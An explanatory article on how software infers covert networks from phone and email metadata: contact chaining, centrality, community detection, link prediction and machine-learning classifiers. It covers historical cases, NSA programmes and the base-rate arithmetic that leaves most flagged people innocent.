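# AI inference of hidden influence networks from communications metadata, and its misuse

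## Communications metadata and what can be inferred from it

Communications metadata is data about a communication other than its content, such as the sender, recipient, time, duration, place and device. Intelligence agencies, police forces and researchers use it to work out who belongs to a hidden group, who organises it and whom it influences, without reading a message. Analysts once did this by hand for a few dozen radio stations or suspects, but software, including machine learning, can now do it for millions of phones and accounts.

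The US National Security Agency's *Transparency Report* (2016) explains the agency's searches of phone records with an invented case in which (202) 555-1234 calls (301) 555-4321. A call detail record is the phone company's log entry for a call or text, without its content. It holds the two numbers, the time and length of the call, and codes for the SIM card and the handset. Under the American statute that governed these searches, it also excludes the callers' names and addresses, their payment details and the location of either phone. Phone companies often log location as well, and investigators can obtain it under other legal regimes. An email header holds two addresses, a time and the servers that passed the message along. A public post carries an account name and a time, which an analyst can use without reading the text.

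Suppose the 301 number then calls (410) 555-5678. An analyst can map these contacts with three nodes, each a person or account, and two edges, each a recorded or inferred tie between two nodes. If the 202 number was already under suspicion, it is the seed, the starting point of the search. Each step along an edge is a hop, so the 301 number is one hop from the seed and the 410 number is two. Contact chaining means collecting a seed's contacts, then their contacts, out to a set number of hops.

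A court had to agree that there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" tying the 202 number to international terrorism. The other two numbers entered the agency's results because of a call, and no one had to suspect their users of anything. The person on the 410 number might never have heard of the person on the 202 number.

The analyst hopes to find a covert network in such a map, a group whose members conceal their ties or their common purpose. Concealment makes the map hard to finish. Gerdes points out in *Illuminating Dark Networks* that researchers can give a questionnaire to everyone in an office or a school, but not to everyone in a trafficking ring. Members also have families, landlords and colleagues who know nothing about the group, so it is often unclear where the group stops.

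### Contact, influence and purpose

Readers of a map like this can easily confuse three separate claims: that two people are in contact, that one of them influences the other, and that their purpose is illicit. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

Call detail records come close to proving contact, though only between phone numbers. The NSA counted targets separately from numbers, so one target with four approved numbers counted as one, and two targets who shared a number counted as two. To identify the people involved, an investigator needs the subscriber's name and then evidence that a particular person was using the phone, such as a camera image or a witness. People also stage traffic to mislead anyone listening. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Japanese navy moved its aircraft carriers' radio operators ashore so that any Americans listening in would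 think the fleet was still in port, according to *Introducing Traffic Analysis* (Danezis and Clayton, 2007).

Influence means that one party's actions change another's. To show it, an investigator needs to know the order of events and have some idea of what the second person would have done anyway. Two people who post the same slogan within an hour may have read the same news, or they may be friends because they already agreed. Better evidence would be the messages themselves, testimony, or a repeated pattern in which one person's behaviour changes after contact but not without it. Researchers on covert networks mostly do not try to show influence. Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen (*In the Shadow of Silence*, 2025) explain that they and others favour edges without arrows, because an arrow implies that one person acted on another, and an outside observer would have to guess at the intention.

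A common shortcut is to infer influence from centrality, a measure of how important a node's position is by some stated definition. The simplest version counts a node's edges. Studies of ordinary groups have repeatedly found that well-connected people tend to be powerful, but Elisa Bienenstock and Michael Salwen, in their chapter of the volume that Gerdes edited, call it a fallacy to infer power from connections alone. Mailroom staff and pizza deliverers have many contacts but little power. As a cautionary case, Bienenstock and Salwen cite Abu Zubaydah, whom President George W. Bush described in 2002 as al-Qaeda's chief of operations. A journalist later described him as a minor logistics man who booked travel for wives and children. Bienenstock and Salwen do not know whether network data contributed to that mistake, but they argue that it easily could have, because a travel agent's phone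 traffic looks like a commander's.

A group's purpose is even harder to infer than its chain of command, since a proven chain of command could belong to a smuggling ring or a trade union. Secrecy does not establish purpose either. Oliver's (2014) research review, *Covert networks*, separates covert from illegal in a two-by-two table that classes spies abroad as covert and legal (for the state that sends them) and Charles Taylor's Liberia as overt and illegal. The covert groups in the studies she reviewed include suffragettes, persecuted minorities, Freemasons and swingers, along with terrorists and drug traffickers. She adds that maps of terrorist groups often include relatives who are not terrorists.

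In E-International Relations, Kristan Wheaton and Melonie Richey describe a small failure of network analysis. In early 2013 one of them used it on social media to try to locate violent extremists, and the search returned journalists, students of international relations and ordinary people who were following the news. Interest in the subject had left much the same traces as involvement in it. To establish an illicit purpose, an investigator needs other evidence: message content, documents, payments, seized goods or a witness.

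### How to score a method

Researchers can count a method's successes and errors by testing it on a group whose membership they know. In the invented example below, a method has searched 1,000 people, 50 of whom belong to the group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Non-members | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of members whom the method flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is 40 out of 78, or 51%. The false positive rate, the share of non-members whom the method flags, is 38 out of 950, or 4%.

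The false positive rate of 4% is the share of non-members the method wrongly flags, not the share of people on its list who are innocent. That share is nearly half. Non-members outnumber members by 19 to 1, so 4% of them is almost as many people as the members the method correctly flags.

All three figures also depend on the threshold the user chooses. Most methods give each person a score, and a lower threshold catches more members but also more non-members. The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the method scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two members score 9 and 5, and three non-members score 7, 3 and 1, the member scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC is a fair summary of how well a method ranks people, but it does not measure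 how many people the police would visit by mistake.

Researchers can use any of these metrics to evaluate any of the three claims. If a method has an AUC of 0.95 at predicting which people phone each other, that score measures only how well it predicts contact. Researchers would need a separate test to measure how well it identifies leaders or criminals.

### From radio nets to phone records

Armies were the first to do this systematically. They call it traffic analysis, which means studying who transmits to whom, when and how much, without breaking the cipher. An NSA history, *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, credits the Japanese navy with the first use in war, in 1904, after its ships picked up a message from a Russian squadron cruising secretly south of Tokyo Bay.

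French analysts in the First World War had little success at first in reading German messages, so they sorted the stations by behaviour. A station that always exchanged messages with the same set of correspondents was probably a headquarters, and the correspondents were its subordinates. Subordinates that transmitted "thick and fast" were probably cavalry, while those that sent little were probably infantry divisions or army corps, which moved slowly. Shared first letters in the call signs showed which cavalry divisions belonged together, and signal strength gave a rough position. From this the French identified four main German combat groups at the outbreak of war, and unencrypted German messages later confirmed the diagrams they had drawn.

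This inference was about authority, not just contact, and it was correct. But the French had two advantages that are rare elsewhere. An army's messages follow its chain of command, so who answers whom is a good guide to who commands whom. The French were also able to check their answer. According to Danezis and Clayton, British analysts did something similar with the German air force's radio network in 1941. They confirmed that a unit had nine aircraft rather than twelve, which improved the estimate of the whole force.

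Scholars usually date the academic study of covert networks to a 1981 paper on secret societies by the sociologist Bonnie Erickson. She defined a secret society as "a persisting pattern of relationship which links participants in secret activities", a definition Oliver still considers among the best available. Erickson stressed that such societies depend on trust between people who already knew each other. This makes them harder to detect from metadata, because people with established relationships do not need to phone each other much.

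Valdis Krebs, a consultant who normally mapped working relationships inside companies, ran into that problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (Krebs 2002) drew mainly on newspaper reports of who had lived, studied, trained, travelled or met with whom. He found ties between only 27 of the 171 possible pairs among the 19 hijackers. The average distance between two of them was 4.75 steps, very long for so small a group, and some men on the same plane were more than two steps apart. Adding six short-lived ties from documented meetings, including one in Las Vegas, cut the average to 2.79. The strong ties from school and training camps were mostly dormant while the men were in America, and foreign intelligence revealed them after the attack.

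Krebs then added the hijackers' known contacts, which produced a map of 37 people. Mohamed Atta, by then widely known as the ringleader, had the most ties and the shortest paths to everyone else. Nawaf Alhazmi scored highest on betweenness, which measures how often a person sits on the shortest path between two others. Krebs warned that the figures did not necessarily confirm Atta as leader, since one newly discovered conspirator could change the rankings. *Run the program, join the dots and find the terrorist*, Connor's article for the Independent, quotes another 2002 paper in which Krebs found that Atta led on all three measures and wrote that they "support his leader status". Krebs's two maps of the same plot therefore ranked its central figures differently. He also had the hijackers' names before he started, and he thought that mapping such a network in time to prevent an attack would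 be much harder. He wrote that being a terrorist's contact "does not prove guilt – but it does invite investigation".

Communications metadata became a public controversy in 2013, when the Guardian published a secret American court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Secondary Order* required a Verizon company to give the NSA, every day for about three months, all its call detail records for calls within the United States and between the United States and other countries. The order excluded the content of calls and customers' names, addresses and financial details. Brett Kaufman, of the American Civil Liberties Union, told Courthouse News it was "kind of ludicrous" to think the government could not infer the missing details from the rest.

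According to a passage from the US government's privacy oversight board, reproduced by the blog barnoldlaw (2014), one of 22 designated NSA officials had to approve each seed before analysts could search these records. Analysts could then follow the seed's contacts out to the third hop. Congress changed this system in 2015. As the NSA described the new one in January 2016, the phone companies kept the records and searched them under a court order, and the results stopped at two hops.

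### Why encryption makes metadata more valuable

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. The company that carries the message usually still has to know where to deliver it and when it did so. As more content is encrypted, investigators rely more on this metadata, much as the French did in 1914. *Core illumination traffic analysis in cyberspace*, a paper from NATO's cyber defence centre, says traffic analysis can work "even against unbreakable encryption".

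Cost was another reason to analyze traffic data. Danezis and Clayton conceded in 2007 that traffic data gives lower-quality information than content, but computers could collect and sort it automatically, while a skilled person had to listen to each transmission, often in a foreign language. Agencies therefore used traffic data to pick targets for closer and more expensive surveillance. The cost argument has weakened now that software transcribes and translates speech, but the argument from encryption has not.

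About 97% of mobile messages go through messaging apps and 3% through traditional texts, according to the European Commission's *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement* (2025). The Commission calls the apps' content "practically inaccessible" to police, which it attributes to inconsistent national rules and providers based abroad. The Council of the European Union's *Access to data for effective criminal investigations* (2025) adds end-to-end encryption to the list of obstacles. Both institutions want clearer rules that make companies keep metadata for a set period. So does the EU police agency Europol, whose 2025 threat assessment found current collection too limited, according to TechRadar's *Europol doesn't only want an encryption backdoor, but also your metadata*. The Commission calls metadata critical in most criminal investigations and cites a Spanish case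 in which stored location data led police to a missing woman, put the suspect in the same area and ruled out other people. The case is good evidence that metadata is useful for locating phones, but it doesn't show that metadata can uncover a network.

Privacy law has begun to treat the combination of records as the danger. A list of call times or a list of phone masts reveals little on its own, but together they can show where someone sleeps and whom they call from there. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises an opinion on a Belgian retention law by Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court. He would let states require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data only under strict conditions, including a "genuinely watertight separation" between categories of data for as long as the companies hold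 them.

### Two uses

People who want to expose hidden power can use these methods. Amateur plane-spotters around the world wrote down aircraft identification numbers, and Danezis and Clayton credit their notes with helping to prove that the CIA was secretly flying terrorism suspects to third countries for imprisonment and interrogation. The notes recorded flights rather than calls, but the reasoning was the same. Combining many entries that were dull on their own revealed an organisation that was trying to stay hidden.

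A government that wants to find dissidents can also take one known organiser's phone as the seed and identify everyone within two hops of it. The software needs no change for this, and an outsider is unlikely to be able to tell from the shape of the resulting map what sort of group it shows. Januar and colleagues report that covert networks in general are neither distinctively sparser nor denser than ordinary social networks.

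## How software turns records into a map of a hidden network

Software that maps a hidden network usually merges identifiers, draws edges, chains outwards from a seed, splits the result into communities, ranks the nodes and predicts missing ties, roughly in that order. The analyst makes a choice at each step, and an early mistake affects every later step.

### Merging identifiers

One person may have two phones, a work email address and a name that people spell differently. The software has to combine these into a single node before it can count that person's contacts. In *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks*, Boudourides (2026) built a network from published emails of the financier Jeffrey Epstein by collecting the sender, recipients and time of each message and then merging the variant spellings of each name.

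The analyst chooses how closely two records must match. Dempsey warns in *Social Network Analytics in Policing and Security* that a system may record a "common address" for two people who merely live in the same block of flats, or even the same postcode. A strict rule can split one person into two nodes, each with only some of the contacts, while a loose rule can merge two people into one. Suppose it merges two men called John Smith, one of whom phones a drug gang and the other a church choir. Smith then looks like the link between two organisations, and every singer is two hops from every gang member.

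Merging identifiers that appear to belong to one person can also widen a search. According to the blog emptywheel, the NSA had software that automatically chained from any identifier it believed to belong to the same user as an approved seed. A wrong match would have made the software chain from a stranger's phone. The court's orders did not cover this automatic chaining, and the agency shut it down in 2009.

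### Deciding what counts as an edge

Phone records include wrong numbers, calls to plumbers and calls from call centres. Blondel, Decuyper and Krings (2015), in *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis*, describe how researchers filter out such calls. One team kept a link between two people only if each had called the other and they had made at least six calls in six months. This removed a large fraction of the links but only a small fraction of the calls. Another team compared a network of all calls with one that linked only people who had called each other. Some nodes in the first network had up to 30,000 contacts, while the maximum in the second was about 150, a plausible number for one person.

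These filters work well for studying ordinary friendships but less well for finding conspirators, because a courier may call only once, and a boss may give orders by phone and never take a call. Blondel and colleagues report that the strongest ties mostly lie inside dense clusters, while weaker ties connect the clusters. A threshold on the number of calls will therefore tend to delete the ties that an investigator needs to find a go-between.

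The analyst must also decide how to weight an edge. Researchers have not agreed on how to combine calls and texts, and counting only one skews the map by age because younger and older people use them differently. In most pairs, one person makes most of the calls, which an edge without a direction doesn't show. The period the records cover matters too, because a holiday week gives a different network from a normal week.

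Software can also infer edges from location. One chapter in the volume Gerdes edited describes "geotimehashing", which infers a relationship when two people repeatedly turn up at the same place. Dempsey uses an invented pub, the Fox and Hounds, to warn about this kind of inference. If drinking there counts as an edge, the software will link many people with no real evidence that any of them know each other.

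### Chaining outwards from a seed

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, gives an example of why agencies want a second hop. Investigators know about a suspect, A, and a senior terrorist leader, C, but not about B, who talks to both. One hop from A shows only a call to an unknown number. A second hop shows that this number also connects to C, so B may be a cutout, a go-between who lets A and C avoid direct contact.

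The second hop also brings in many other people. If everyone had 150 contacts and each contact added 149 new people, two hops would reach 150 + (150 × 149) = 22,500 people, and a third would add more than 3.3 million. Friends share contacts, which lowers these figures, but one call centre can raise them by tens of thousands. In 2018, the NSA collected 434 million records on more than 19 million phone numbers under 14 court orders, according to PCLOB. That is about 1.4 million numbers per order, some 60 times the 22,500 in the example, and businesses with many callers probably account for part of the gap.

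Analysts therefore exclude some numbers from the map. The NSA kept a "defeat list" of identifiers it considered to have little analytic value, according to the blog Electrospaces (2016), though the official review that mentions the list redacts the reasons for putting a number on it. Such a list keeps businesses like pizzerias from filling the map, but it also removes a conspirator who borrows a pizzeria's phone.

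A chain can only reach people who are in the records. Dempsey points out that a police database holds people the police have already dealt with, so it misses anyone who has escaped their attention. He adds that someone innocently linked to an offender may therefore look more involved than they would in fuller data. He would treat any connection beyond the first hop with caution and ask for more evidence of a real association.

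### Splitting the map into communities

Community detection divides a network into clusters with many edges inside them and few between them. A common way to score a division is modularity:

Q = sum over all communities of [ L/m − (D/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the whole network, L is the number inside the community, and D is the number of edge-ends belonging to its members. L/m is the share of edges that fall inside the community. The squared term is the expected share if each person kept the same number of contacts but those contacts were random.

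Two triangles of friends joined by one edge have seven edges in all. Each triangle has three edges inside it (L = 3), and its members' edge counts add up to seven (D = 7), so it scores 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18. The division into two triangles therefore scores about 0.36, while treating all six people as one community scores 1 − 1 = 0. The software tries many divisions and keeps the highest-scoring one it finds.

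Analysts choose how finely to divide the network. In a very large network, modularity tends to rise when small clusters merge, so a cell of eight people in a country's phone records can end up inside a much larger community. Analysts can change a setting to get smaller clusters, but because modularity measures only how densely people are in contact, they also get thousands of families, offices and football teams.

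Some researchers look for a particular shape instead. In *The Use of Structures in Communication Networks to Track Membership*, Eiselt and Bhadury propose searching for a "broom", in which an order passes down a chain of command until one member distributes it to all the foot soldiers. They expect chains of four to eight people and would overlay records from several periods to remove contacts that do not recur. They acknowledge that forwarded jokes and Ponzi schemes also spread through chains and bursts. They illustrate the idea with a small set of example calls and write that it needs extensive field tests.

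### Ranking the nodes

The simplest centrality score, a count of edges, is the degree, written k(v) for node v. Betweenness, the shortest-path score that put Nawaf Alhazmi first in Krebs's map, has this formula:

B(v) = sum over all pairs s, t of [ σ(s,t,v) / σ(s,t) ]

The letters s and t stand for any two people other than v. σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between them, and σ(s,t,v) is the number of those that pass through v. If two shortest paths connect s and t, and v is on one of them, v gets half a point.

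Dempsey uses a network of four people in which A knows B, C and D, and B and C also know each other. A has a degree of 3. A's betweenness is 2, because B and C can each reach D only through A. Everyone else's betweenness is 0.

This formula counts only the shortest paths. *Using Social Network Analysis to Combat Organized Crime* calls it a strong assumption that people always take the shortest path, and describes an older index by Leo Katz that counts every route but gives less weight to longer ones. A smuggler may prefer a longer route because it is harder to trace. Betweenness is also sensitive to gaps in the records, since a single missing edge can change many shortest paths. A chapter in the volume edited by Gerdes uses sampling to estimate how much confidence a centrality score deserves, and finds that analysts are typically far too optimistic.

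An important person can rank near the bottom even when the score is correct. Bomb makers and encryption specialists are hard to replace, but Eiselt and Bhadury note that they tend to be at the edge of a network, with few connections.

### Finding Paul Revere by hand

In June 2013, days after the Verizon order became public, the sociologist Kieran Healy published *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere*, a spoof memo written as if by a British intelligence analyst in 1772. Healy (2013) took membership lists for seven groups in colonial Boston, which the historian David Hackett Fischer had compiled, and made a table of 254 people. Each entry was 1 if the person belonged to the group and 0 if not. The table contained no information about what anyone had said or done.

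The arithmetic is easier to follow with five people and three groups. The first four rows come from Healy's table. Revere's row comes from Paul Revere House's *Paul Revere's Politics*, which lists all three among the groups he took part in.

| | St Andrew's Lodge | North Caucus | Long Room Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Adams | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Samuel Adams | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dr Allen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gilbert Ash | 1 | 0 | 0 |
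| Paul Revere | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we call this table A, its transpose, Aᵀ, has the groups as rows and the people as columns. Multiplying A by Aᵀ gives a table with people as both rows and columns. The software fills in the cell for two people by multiplying their entries for each group and adding up the results. For Samuel Adams and Revere this is (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2, so they shared two groups. For Ash and Revere it is (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 1, and for Ash and Samuel Adams it is 0.

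| | J. Adams | S. Adams | Allen | Ash | Revere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. Adams | – | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| S. Adams | 2 | – | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Allen | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Ash | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Revere | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |

A list of clubs has become a social network. Revere has a degree of 4, both Adamses and Allen have 3, and Ash has 1. Ash can reach the other three men only through Revere, so Revere's betweenness is 3 and everyone else's is 0. (Multiplying in the other order, Aᵀ times A, gives a table of groups by groups, in which each cell counts the members two groups had in common.)

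Revere also had the highest betweenness score of all 254 people, at 3,839, followed by Thomas Urann at 2,185 and Joseph Warren at 1,817. On eigenvector centrality, which gives more credit for contacts who are central, he came fourth with 0.99, just behind three men with 1.00. A later correction to the data changed some of Healy's figures.

Revere, the man at the top of the list, was a dissident, though Healy's fictional analyst calls him a traitor. He made engravings against British policy and became a trusted messenger for the revolutionaries.

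The result depends heavily on which groups are in the table. Without the lodge column, Revere's row is identical to those of John and Samuel Adams, and his betweenness falls from 3 to 0. The historian J. L. Bell, in Boston 1775's *Mr. Adjutant Daws & the Sergeants* (2019), calls Fischer's data seriously flawed and objects to all three columns of the small table. The lodge had no overt political purpose, and Revere and Warren helped to lead it. Records survive for the caucus in the North End, where Revere lived, but not for similar caucuses in other parts of Boston. The earliest source for the Long Room Club dates from decades later. Bell still thinks the conclusion about Revere's and Warren's networks is sound. Shin-Kap Han's *The Other Ride of Paul Revere* (2009) also calls the two men "bridges par excellence", but it uses Fischer's data too, so it is not an independent check.

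Shared membership is also weaker evidence of a connection than a phone call, since two members of a large lodge might never have spoken. Healy's table could not have revealed Revere's purpose. Fischer had chosen most of the groups because they were political, and he already knew how events had turned out.

### Predicting missing ties

Link prediction scores pairs of people who have no recorded tie. The simplest score counts their shared contacts:

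common neighbours(i,j) = | N(i) ∩ N(j) |

N(i) is the set of i's contacts, ∩ means the people who are in both sets, and the vertical bars mean "how many". The Adamic-Adar score gives less weight to shared contacts who know a lot of people:

Adamic-Adar(i,j) = sum over every shared contact z of [ 1 / log k(z) ]

Here k(z) is z's number of ties. In the small Boston table, Ash and Samuel Adams share one contact, Revere, who has four ties. Their common-neighbours score is 1 and their Adamic-Adar score, with natural logarithms, is 1/log 4 = 0.72. The Adamic-Adar score would be 0.20 if their only shared contact had 150 ties, and 0.10 if it were a call centre with 30,000. This makes sense because two people who both know a recluse are more likely to know each other than two people who both phone the same bank.

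Both formulas rely on the idea that people with mutual friends tend to meet. Organisers of a covert network may work hard to keep such people apart. Eiselt and Bhadury quote Osama bin Laden on the September 11 hijackers: "One group of people did not know the other group." Link prediction could add ties that the organisers had deliberately avoided, and it would give a score of zero to two conspirators with no recorded contact in common.

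Boudourides also notes that the gaps in records of covert groups are not random, because the people at most risk avoid channels that leave a trace. If an analyst adds the predicted ties to the map and ranks everyone again, a person can rise to the top of the ranking because of predicted calls that never happened.

### Learning from known members

With machine learning, the analyst no longer has to pick one formula and can instead train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Each person in the training data has a label, "member" or "non-member", and a list of features, such as number of contacts, share of calls made at night and number of calls to known suspects. The software adjusts the weight on each feature until its scores separate members from non-members as well as possible, then scores everyone else.

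A graph neural network learns from the edges as well. It starts with a list of numbers describing each person and updates the list in rounds, using the descriptions of that person's neighbours:

new h(v) = f( W₁ h(v) + W₂ × the average of h(u) over v's neighbours u )

h(v) is the description of person v. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that the software learns in training, and f is a simple function that lets it learn more than straight-line relationships.

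In a simplified example, A has called B and B has called C, but A and C have never been in contact. Each person's description is a single number, which starts at 1 for A, the only known suspect, and at 0 for B and C. In each round, a person's new number is half their old number plus half the average of their neighbours' numbers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
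| After round 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

After two rounds, C has a score above zero because of A, just as a two-hop chain from A would have reached C. A trained network has an advantage over plain chaining because it can learn to give this kind of link a lot of weight or almost none. But its weights are much harder for an investigator or judge to inspect than a list of calls.

One such network, CHESHIRE, scores whole sets of people instead of pairs, which suits a search for cells. Boudourides tested it by hiding 30% of the ties and groups in each network and checking whether CHESHIRE could tell the hidden ones from random sets of people of the same size. A test like this needs no list of known members, because the right answers are already in the records, but it measures only how well the software recovers contact.

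Membership labels have to come from outside the call records. Police can take them from convictions, arrests, informants or a suspect's own admission. The volume edited by Gerdes includes a chapter on GANG, a program that the Chicago Police Department used experimentally to estimate how far someone who does not admit membership belongs to a street gang.

There are few known members to train a classifier on. The six covert groups that Boudourides used, reconstructed with the help of investigators' records, range from 9 to 50 people, while a phone company has millions of customers. Known members are also unrepresentative because they are the ones who got caught, so a classifier trained on them may learn the habits of careless members, or of members in neighbourhoods with more police. The "non-member" labels are unreliable too. They usually mean that nobody has identified the person as a member,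 so the best-hidden members appear in the training data as non-members.

### What a centrality score means

*Covert network analysis* (Bienenstock and Salwen, 2015) argues that analysts have "put the cart before the horse" by applying network scores to ever larger datasets as though a score meant the same thing for any kind of tie and any size of network. Sociologists developed these scores on small groups that they also studied in other ways, so they could check whether central people were powerful. The paper's counterexamples come from research on exchange, in which people bargain with those they have ties to.

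Suppose five people stand in a line, A–B–C–D–E, and can deal only with their immediate neighbors. If the ties carry messages, C is the most important because C lies on the shortest path between four pairs of other people, while B and D each lie on three. This count is called betweenness. If the ties are sales and each person can make only one deal at a time, B can demand a good price from A, who has no one else to deal with, and D can do the same to E. C has to compete with A for B, or with E for D, so C is in a weak position despite having the highest betweenness. Eiselt and Bhadury credit an early version of this point to Phillip Bonacich, who argued in 1987 that power comes from connections to people who are themselves powerless.

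A drug ring's phone records could include both calls that pass along orders and calls that arrange drug sales, and the two kinds of tie would look the same in the log. Bienenstock and Salwen want researchers to test each measure under a broad range of conditions before anyone uses it in operations. They worry that bad results will discredit a useful method, and that people will act on those results. In their cautionary case, Abu Zubaydah, who booked travel, went through "enhanced" interrogation 83 times.

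Defenders of centrality have mostly responded by narrowing their claims. According to Gerdes's summary of another chapter in the same volume, Arney, Bell, Coronges and Merkl find that the traditional measures work within subgroups, such as the openly illegal part of an organisation, but question their relevance to the whole network. In his own chapter, Gerdes argues for separating types of relationship and weighting them. He found that treating all ties alike gives inaccurate results, and he thinks many published studies need re-evaluation. Bonacich devised a measure that can be adjusted so that well-connected contacts either raise or lower a person's score.

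Dempsey is sceptical of scores but defends the map. He estimates that about 90% of the effective use of these networks is simply drawing them, without centrality scores, so that an investigator can see who is linked to whom and check how.

The objection seems right about influence and is largely accepted in the replies. To pick the right subgroup, the right weights or the right setting for Bonacich's measure, an analyst has to know what passes between the people on the map, and call detail records do not contain that information.

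## What probability theory says about accuracy

In the invented example of 1,000 people, one person in 20 belonged to the group, and nearly half of the people the method flagged were not members. Members of a real covert network are usually much rarer than one in 20, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of flagged people who are innocent. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how quickly that share grows.

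### Precision and the base rate

The base rate, b, is the share of true members in the population searched. Let r be the recall and f the false positive rate. A population of N people contains bN members, and the method flags r × bN of them. It also flags f × (1 − b)N of the non-members. Precision is the flagged members divided by everyone flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = (r × b) / [ r × b + f × (1 − b) ]

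Suppose an agency searches the phone records of 100 million people for a network of 1,000, using a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The detector flags 990 members of the network. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 people, which is 99,999. Only 990 of the 100,989 people flagged are members, so its precision is about 1%. The agency could truthfully advertise this detector as 99.9% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate.

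Suppose the agency starts from a known member and runs the same detector on the 25,000 people within two hops. Researchers estimated roughly that reach for one phone, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). If 20 of the 25,000 are members, precision rises to 44%.

| Search | People | Members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
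|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |
| Two hops from a member | 25,000 | 20 | 19.8 | 25 | 44% |
| Two hops from a wrong number | 25,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 | 1% |

(The fractions are averages over many such searches.)

The detector is equally good in both rows, since a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a member by r/f, which is 990, in each. Across the whole population, the odds start at 1 to 99,999, and a flag raises them to only about 1 to 101. Near the known member, they start at 1 to 1,249, and a flag raises them to about 1 to 1.3. The whole improvement comes from the known member, who led the agency to a population in which members are 80 times as common.

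If the seed is a mistake, the people around that number are no more likely to be members than anyone else, so precision falls back to 1%. If half of an agency's seeds are wrong, its overall precision is about 29%. Even a search from a correct seed cannot find 980 of the 1,000 members.

The 44% is probably too high as well, since it was calculated as if the detector were as good at clearing a member's friends as at clearing strangers. Relatives, flatmates and colleagues share a member's contacts, places and hours. If the false positive rate among them were 1% instead of 0.1%, precision would be 7%.

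### Why a high AUC can mislead

Link prediction has an even lower base rate, because it searches pairs of people. A town of 10,000 people has almost 50 million possible pairs. Suppose 5,000 of those pairs have a tie that is missing from the records, and a method ranks all 5,000 above 99% of the false pairs but below the other 1%. Its AUC is 0.99, but an analyst working down the list would have to check about 500,000 false pairs before reaching a true tie. Flagging every pair down to the last true tie would give a precision of about 1%.

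A researcher might test the same method on the 5,000 true ties and 5,000 randomly chosen false pairs. Only about 50 false pairs would outrank the true ones, so precision would be 99%. The AUC would be 0.99 in both cases, because it does not depend on how many true and false pairs there are.

### How the search grows with each hop

Each hop multiplies the number of phones reached. If each phone has d contacts and none are shared, about d to the power h phones are h hops from the seed. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) uses a figure of 75 contacts per phone, half that of the earlier example, and even then the third hop takes in over 420,000 numbers. The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012, and the board calculated that three hops from that many seeds would bring in records involving more than 120 million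 phone numbers. So a search that starts from suspects can become as large as the bulk search of 100 million people.

Each hop also tends to lower the base rate, if members are more common close to the seed. Suppose a third hop expands the search from 25,000 people, 20 of them members, to 1 million people, 100 of them members. The detector flags 99 members, five times as many as before, but about 1,000 innocent people, 40 times as many. Precision falls from 44% to 9%.

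Hubs, the numbers that very many people call or receive calls from, make the growth faster than the formula suggests. For *MetaPhone*, Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler (2013) collected phone records from hundreds of volunteers. Only two of the volunteers had ever called each other, but shared outside numbers connected more than 90% of the group in a single network. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5% of the volunteers. T-Mobile then had over 45 million American subscribers, so one call to voicemail could put tens of millions of people within two hops of a suspect. Skype's shared outgoing numbers, Google's verification calls, FedEx and telephone spammers had similar effects.

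An average number of contacts hides this problem. A phone number with a million callers is far more likely to be among a suspect's contacts than one with ten, so chains of contacts reach hubs much more often than a random sample of phones would. Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023) report in *Detrimental network effects in privacy* that, in a network of 1.4 million phones, collecting data from a random 0.01% of the phones revealed 18.6% of all communications at two hops and 86.6% at three. They think hubs probably explain why the network was so exposed.

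Hubs lower precision because they bring in ordinary members of the public. Suppose the known member in the table once phoned a delivery company that a million other people also called. At the population's base rate, ten of those callers would belong to the network. The search would cover 30 members among 1,025,000 people, and precision would fall from 44% to about 3%. Putting the company's number on a defeat list would prevent this.

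### Card fraud and terrorism

Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, drew a policy conclusion from this kind of arithmetic in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They objected to "predictive data mining", which searches everyone's records for a statistical pattern that marks out terrorists, but not to following links from known suspects.

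Credit-card companies can build a model of fraud because they see many thousands of confirmed cases a year. Jonas and Harper counted one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned differently, and concluded that there was no pattern for software to learn. Software can instead look for anything unusual, but everyone is unusual in some way, and terrorists can take care to behave normally.

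Mistakes also do more harm in terrorism investigations than in marketing. Jonas and Harper estimated that more than 90% of the people a marketer targets buy nothing. Each failed attempt costs the marketer perhaps a dollar and takes a moment of the recipient's time. A wrong lead in a terrorism case wastes investigators' time and exposes an innocent person to surveillance.

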